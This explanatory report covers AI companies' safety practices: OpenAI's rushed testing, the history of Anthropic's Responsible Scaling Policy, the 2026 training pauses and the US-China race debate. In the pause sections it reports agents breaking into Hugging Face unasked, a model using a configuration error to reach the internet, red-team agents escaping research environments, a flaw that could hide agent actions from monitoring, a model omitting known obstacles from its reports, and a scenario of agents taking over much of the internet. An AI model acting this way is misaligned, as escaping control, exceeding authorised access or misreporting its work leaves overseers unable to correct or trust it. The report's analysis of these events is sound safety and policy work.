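Other companies besides OpenAI fell behind on safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks afterwards. Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025, but described its tests for weapons and cyberattacks briefly and gave no scores. Gaps in safety documents matter more for Meta than for the others, because it also published the model's weights.

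When a company publishes a card late, the public doesn't get its evidence in time. The company may still have tested on schedule, because writing and approving a report also takes weeks.

Comparative ratings generally put OpenAI near the top. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies got a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so low grades help its case, but that interest can't easily explain the order of the companies.

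Jennifer Wang and colleagues produced a similar ranking in 2025 when they examined how well 16 companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83% of the possible points, and the average was roughly 50%. The average for the commitment to protect model weights from theft was 17%.

Outsiders can grade only what a company publishes, so these scores favor companies that disclose more. A company that tests a model for one week and describes the tests well can score higher than one that tests for three months and says little. OpenAI's high ranking therefore doesn't contradict anything its testers told newspapers.

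### Did the haste cause harm?

There is good evidence that deadlines shortened OpenAI's safety tests. Two newspapers found it independently, a year apart, and for GPT-4o a member of the responsible team confirmed the main facts. Most of the sources were anonymous, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, but OpenAI has disputed the consequences more than the timing.

It is hard to show that longer testing would have prevented any particular harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI and allege that it rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The tests the Washington Post described covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so another month of them might not have revealed how the model responds to a suicidal teenager,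 though a broader set of tests might have.

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that OpenAI secured its tests too late than that it tested too briefly. The models escaped from a test environment before OpenAI had released them, so more testing before the launch could not have prevented the escape. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating required most safeguards only by the time of deployment.

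California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. To prove that the culture led to the incidents, the state would have to show that staff skipped or shortened a specific precaution because of a deadline and that an incident resulted. A court can order OpenAI to hand over schedules, test results and internal messages, which newspapers and outside evaluators can only ask for.

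## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. No other AI company had published rules of this kind. Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them, and it dropped that promise in February 2026.

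### Levels, thresholds and the pledge

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the biosafety levels laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a dangerous ability a model might have, called a threshold, with the safeguards Anthropic needs once a model has it. The company's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that wouldn't have happened without the model.

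| Level | Abilities of the model | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2) | Security against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a published model card |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself and acting alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat | Experts try to misuse the model for catastrophic harm and fail; software detects attempts |
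| ASL-4 | Left open in 2023 | Left open | Left open |

Anthropic had to put the required protection against theft in place before it trained a model at a given level, and meet the conditions for use before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Otherwise, it pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

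The policy set out a fixed procedure for Anthropic to follow if a test showed a warning sign. If the next level's safeguards were already in place, training would continue. If not, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict, in which case it would write a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock its weights and consider deleting them.

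The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In the worst case, a model would fall just below the trigger at one test and reach four times that effective compute by the next. The danger point would still be 6/4 = 1.5 times higher.

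In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one field it hadn't designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict abilities that precisely. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it made the buffer a goal rather than a requirement and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

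In the first version, Anthropic took little account of rivals. It measured a model's danger against a world without advanced AI, so that it could not use other companies' dangerous models to justify its own. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

### How Claude Opus 4 reached ASL-3

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. By then the policy required the company to show that a model was still far enough from a threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a TIME report that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low, so it treated the threshold as reached.

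To meet the conditions for use, Anthropic ran classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. To protect the weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them at a low speed. Both safeguards were ready, so the procedure didn't require a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says the classifiers needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that a publicly declared goal got them to cooperate. He is less sure that this protection was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away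 from ordinary security.

Anthropic had also made the ASL-3 rules easier to meet shortly beforehand. Under version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. In March it had dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, so ASL-4 was still not fully defined when Anthropic reached ASL-3.

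### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its policy would also change other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this "race to the top" works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

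thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may name a practice because they expect the company to like it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people. He also objects that Anthropic pulls others into a race towards superintelligence at the same time, and considers its standard of safety far too low to justify this.

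The dates fit Amodei's theory. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. But Anthropic wasn't the only influence on them. Karnofsky and METR had promoted the idea in 2023, and the British government was urging companies to adopt such policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI might well have written a framework without Anthropic's example.

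At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's pledge to pause had thus become a common promise within eight months, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise.

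State laws later made part of this practice compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Karnofsky counts the spread of such rules as a success, but says regulation has not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law that is separate from its own policy.

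Anthropic (2026) says that some other companies introduced classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own, which is the best evidence that its policy influenced actual safeguards elsewhere. But companies may have copied the policy's exceptions too. Williams and Freund report that version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added its own clause on careless rivals six months later, but METR had already recommended such flexibility to all developers in 2023. The order of events doesn't prove imitation in either case.

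### The dispute over Claude 3

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the field. This conflict became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as stronger than GPT-4. Many people working on AI safety were surprised, because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei himself had given him that impression.

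Anthropic had made no such promise in its policy. It came closest in its March 2023 statement of core views, where it said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said that it had held back the first Claude and was releasing it now that the gap to the best public models was smaller. The first remark was about publishing research and the second about a single decision, though a reader could easily take them for a rule. When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

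The Responsible Scaling Policy did not help Anthropic's critics, because its thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether it is the best. Anthropic rated Claude 3 Opus ASL-2, so releasing it broke no written rule. Outsiders can't check what Amodei said in private, but if Moskovitz understood him correctly, Anthropic benefited from a reputation for restraint without ever committing to that restraint in writing.

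### Version 3.0

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards, wider exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More detailed thresholds, no promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower protection against insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral pledge to pause; roadmaps and risk reports |
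| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; Anthropic notes that it may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 (2026), the promise to delay depends on what competitors do and covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

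| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor is careless | The same, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

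In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic has now written something similar into its policy. The first condition will probably seldom apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence is hard to get when the lead changes often and companies keep their unreleased models secret. Karnofsky himself expects little benefit or harm from these clauses as written.

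The exception in version 2.2 had already made the old pledge conditional. The difference, Williams and Freund explain, is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, and now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind. The starting point matters because Anthropic will often not know which situation it is in. The old policy required a pause when Anthropic was unsure, and the new one doesn't.

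Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but turned stronger protection against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, it now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its employees use. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust must approve the report. The first version of the policy ruled out such comparisons.

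### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that risk depends on every developer, so pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Futurism quotes him as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

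This argument depends on how much a pause by one company would raise the risk from the others. If four companies each run a 2% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 5.9%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other three by more than a third, to about 2.7%. Anthropic expects that if it paused, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Those changes could raise the risk by that much, but the company gives no estimate of their effect.

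Anthropic also found the thresholds hard to measure. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show they are safe, but passing doesn't show they are dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act when a model crossed a threshold, but it can't do so with ambiguous evidence.

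Anthropic may also have been unable to meet the next level's safeguards. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers within two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

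Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to see it as more honest than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still think it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely and may encourage other companies to weaken their rules without publishing more in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum budget or staff for safety, which would have cost relatively little. And if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, it should push harder for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's post likewise accused him of avoiding responsibility for the lack of regulation.

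Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism about trust. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but many people thought the company had bound itself to pause, and he says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He had wanted to change the policy since February 2025 and doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

The revisions since then have not restored the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development. In November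 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

### Competition or unclear thresholds?

In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky says it mainly corrected design flaws. Both played a part, but competition probably mattered more. The ASL-3 threshold was also unclear, and Anthropic simply assumed that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, because the safeguards were manageable. This lack of clarity became a serious problem only when the next safeguards might require a long pause, which would hurt Anthropic so much mainly because competitors would continue.

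Clearer thresholds could still have changed the outcome. If Anthropic could have proved that a model was dangerous, a pause might have persuaded others to act. Karnofsky expects that a pause without proof would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

The case of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the two causes working together. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped this threshold. Karnofsky's efforts to revise the policy had begun a year earlier, so the result for Opus 4.6 can't have prompted them, but it shows how soon the old rules might have become burdensome.

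### The refusal to the Defense Department

In the same week, Anthropic risked a large amount of business over a different principle. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each in July 2025. It now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and gave him until that Friday to agree.

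Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

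Anthropic's rivals took the work. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but the contract allowed all lawful uses, so these limits depended heavily on existing law. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveilling Americans. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The added wording is modest evidence for the race to the top, although public criticism of OpenAI may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

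The contract was worth at most 0.6% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The supply-chain designation was a much greater danger, and Anthropic told the court that it could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic also gained from the dispute, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

Anthropic refused even though, by the reasoning of version 3.0, refusing achieved little because the department could buy similar models elsewhere. Anthropic could tell from the contract whether its conditions had been met, so it didn't have to measure an uncertain danger, and it could lose the contract and still train the next Claude. A long pause, by contrast, would have threatened its place at the frontier, and both its income and its strategy for influencing other companies depend on that place.

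## The training pauses of 2026 and the argument about China

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its old promise to pause training. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless halted or postponed some training, and Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. People who had argued about China in general terms now had to estimate how many weeks or months American companies could delay before Chinese companies overtook them.

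### What stopped, and for how long

| Start in 2026 | What stopped | How long | Rivals' releases around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | At least four days | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for its largest planned run | Grok 4.6 (xAI) |
| Summer | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), Grok 4.6 (xAI) |
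| 20 September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Late September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 models (Google) |
| November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Neon (Google), GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) |

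The US government caused the first stop three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Schneider reports in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent a private letter restricting foreign access. The apparent reasons were a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

OpenAI paused training after accidents in its own tests and training. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning while it tightened its controls. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether.

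OpenAI used the 11-day pause to let teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut its training off from the internet and resumed on 1 October. By this account, the short pause improved security. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs.

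OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised and how it told them about its work. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the reporting problem. OpenAI found that it is more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement.

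Anthropic says it delayed its own training to protect the next model's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend. It says no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will delay further if it isn't satisfied in January. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

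Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits. It also notes that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The pre-training delay affects a product that customers would have received only months later, so it is too early to measure the commercial cost of the delay.

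Holding back a finished model gives up more of a lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June.

### How much Amodei thinks democracies can slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company employees, and he uses the letter's title as the name for his goal. He does not want to halt training altogether, and in a second essay at the end of November he called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

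Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a stronger but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little use in a slowdown because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak models of the time. Today's models are strong enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn from them in the time gained.

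Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that such an agreement would need an exemption from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares such a limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks it is barely possible.

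The size of the lead limits the second step. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls and measures against distillation.

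Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two. But in November, according to Freedom Bunker, he said the American lead over China was rarely more than six to 12 months. By his own rule, democracies acting alone could seldom gain even one year. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. He also said American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone has even less time.

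### The responses of companies and governments

Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the proposal too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

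Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he did not want to risk the American lead over China. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for this by calling for both cooperation and stricter chip controls.

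Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their positions as well as the public, so the antitrust exemption would need conditions set by someone other than the companies.

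The Trump administration did accept some of the less demanding ideas. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue. Neither agreement limits the speed of development.

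Amodei asked for binding rules in November. Under his proposal, companies would assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release, and a public authority could block training or use if the danger was unacceptable. After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and the authority could extend the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan does not cover how to keep the regulators in check, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks the leading companies could write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

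### If American companies release models later

Amodei treats the lead as time that a slowdown uses up. ChinaTalk challenged this view in an analysis on 3 December. Chinese laboratories make part of their progress by following American ones, so they may slow down too if American models come out later.

Recent delays in China support the basic idea. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who says better safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release the model in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these safeguards mainly affect post-training in the near term. He expects limits on rented computing power to affect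 the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models more.

ChinaTalk estimates that released Chinese models are about seven months behind released American ones. It adds two months because American companies already hold their models before release, which makes the true gap about nine months. The table covers a scenario in which American companies develop models as fast as before but hold each one for an extra six months. It shows what happens if the delay sets Chinese laboratories back by zero, three or six months.

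| Progress China loses | Gap between released models | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk's example matches the last row, in which the gap between released models doesn't change and the true gap grows. It depends on the doubtful assumption that China loses a month for every month of delay. If China got no help from following American companies, it would be about 13.5 months behind their released models, compared with seven now, so following closes about half the distance. If it still closed half when the released models were six months older, China would lose only three months. The gap between released models would shrink to four months, while the true gap would grow to 12.

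The history of Mythos is another reason for caution. Anthropic withheld it from the general public for months, but Moonshot still presented Kimi K3 in July, only about five months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot could learn from OpenAI's models meanwhile, and it says K3's gains came from changes to the architecture. A delay by one American company does little to hinder Chinese laboratories if another company releases an equally good model.

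Delaying releases would also not prevent accidents inside the laboratories, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. ChinaTalk acknowledges that delays are not pacing, because the companies' unreleased models would keep improving at full speed. The delays mainly give testers more time and keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer.

### If American companies use less compute

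Limits on compute would slow development itself and cost part of the lead. How much they would cost depends on how fast effective compute grows. The Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months implies growth of about 13-fold a year. Halving American compute would then cost

12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

If Chinese laboratories kept gaining as much from following American ones as they do now, the published gap would fall from seven months to just under four. The new American chip rule could recover some of the lost lead. If China lost all the computing power it rents abroad, the American computing advantage before the cut would be 21-fold instead of 16-fold, which would add about 1.3 months to the gap.

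This scenario's weakest assumption is that the companies cut their compute once and then let it grow again as before. A permanent cap would reduce the American lead far more. If a law froze American compute while Chinese compute grew fourfold a year, the 16-fold advantage would shrink to fourfold within a year, and the published gap would nearly disappear. If Chinese compute only doubled each year, the same decline would take two years. A permanent cap would therefore need an agreement with China, or at least regular checks on how much compute Chinese laboratories have.

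Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also concludes that the United States could limit compute and keep its lead. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks lets it do research roughly 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute. On that basis, the American laboratory could give up half its compute and still work about a third faster than the Chinese one, and the freed chips could be used for safety research or for customers.

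Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. He estimates that an American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese laboratory, so four equally large Chinese laboratories would together have more compute than the American company. But China's government would have to make competing companies share their chips and researchers, which would take time and might slow their work at first.

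He also argues that a steady pace might lose little time because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to forced pauses and abandoned a finished model, and by late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It might have avoided some of these losses if it had secured its training earlier. However, the delays were much shorter than the American lead over China, so they don't show that a much longer slowdown would save as much time as it took.

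### Why China might not slow down

Chinese laboratories also do original work, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly feared that such copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. If American models came out later, more Chinese companies might reach the same conclusion. They would probably lose ground at first, but could become better at developing their own methods.

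Z.ai might already be an example. After failing to finish GLM-5.5 on schedule, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says the model performs like models with two to three trillion, but independent tests would have to confirm this.

Using Chinese chips is a second way to become less dependent. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs at the level of the leading Western developers. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek are building systems with Huawei's processors. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

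Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build their own chip supply chain. These incentives make a slowdown of a few months safer than one of several years. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. One person familiar with its operations estimates that Kimi K4 may not come out until mid-2027. If these estimates are right, American companies have more room to slow down in the next year than they may have after Chinese factories catch up.

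Automated research could make the same delay matter much more. If AI begins to do most of the research and makes progress three times as fast, and American companies reach this point seven months before Chinese ones, they will make 21 months' worth of progress at the old speed before the Chinese companies get there. The lag will still be seven months, but the difference in ability will have tripled. Anyone who expects this will be reluctant to give up even one month of the lead.

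But automated research is also what Amodei most wants to slow down, because people may lose control of it. His proposed waiting period would last 60 to 90 days per generation of models, or longer if the authority extended it. If Chinese companies didn't wait, the waits for two or three generations could use up a seven-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller, since researchers could continue to work with older models during the wait.

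The most immediate difficulty is an American company that refuses to slow down. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's models can take customers from Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories can learn from those models. A slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI alone would therefore cost them more business and slow China less than one that covers every American frontier company. This is a stronger argument for a law than for leaving each company to set its own pace.

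### How large a lead is enough?

Qian doubts that better estimates of the lead will settle the argument. Several people in Washington told her that the United States needed to get further ahead before it could slow down comfortably, but none gave a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. She infers from current policies that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". Part of widening the lead is making American AI improve faster, possibly through recursive self-improvement, so preparing for a slowdown can become a reason to speed up.

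Fear of losing the lead can change much faster than the lead itself. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Americans had thought they were pulling away and were now "a little bit afraid". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That reasoning has no clear stopping point, because it would still apply if the lead were twice as long.

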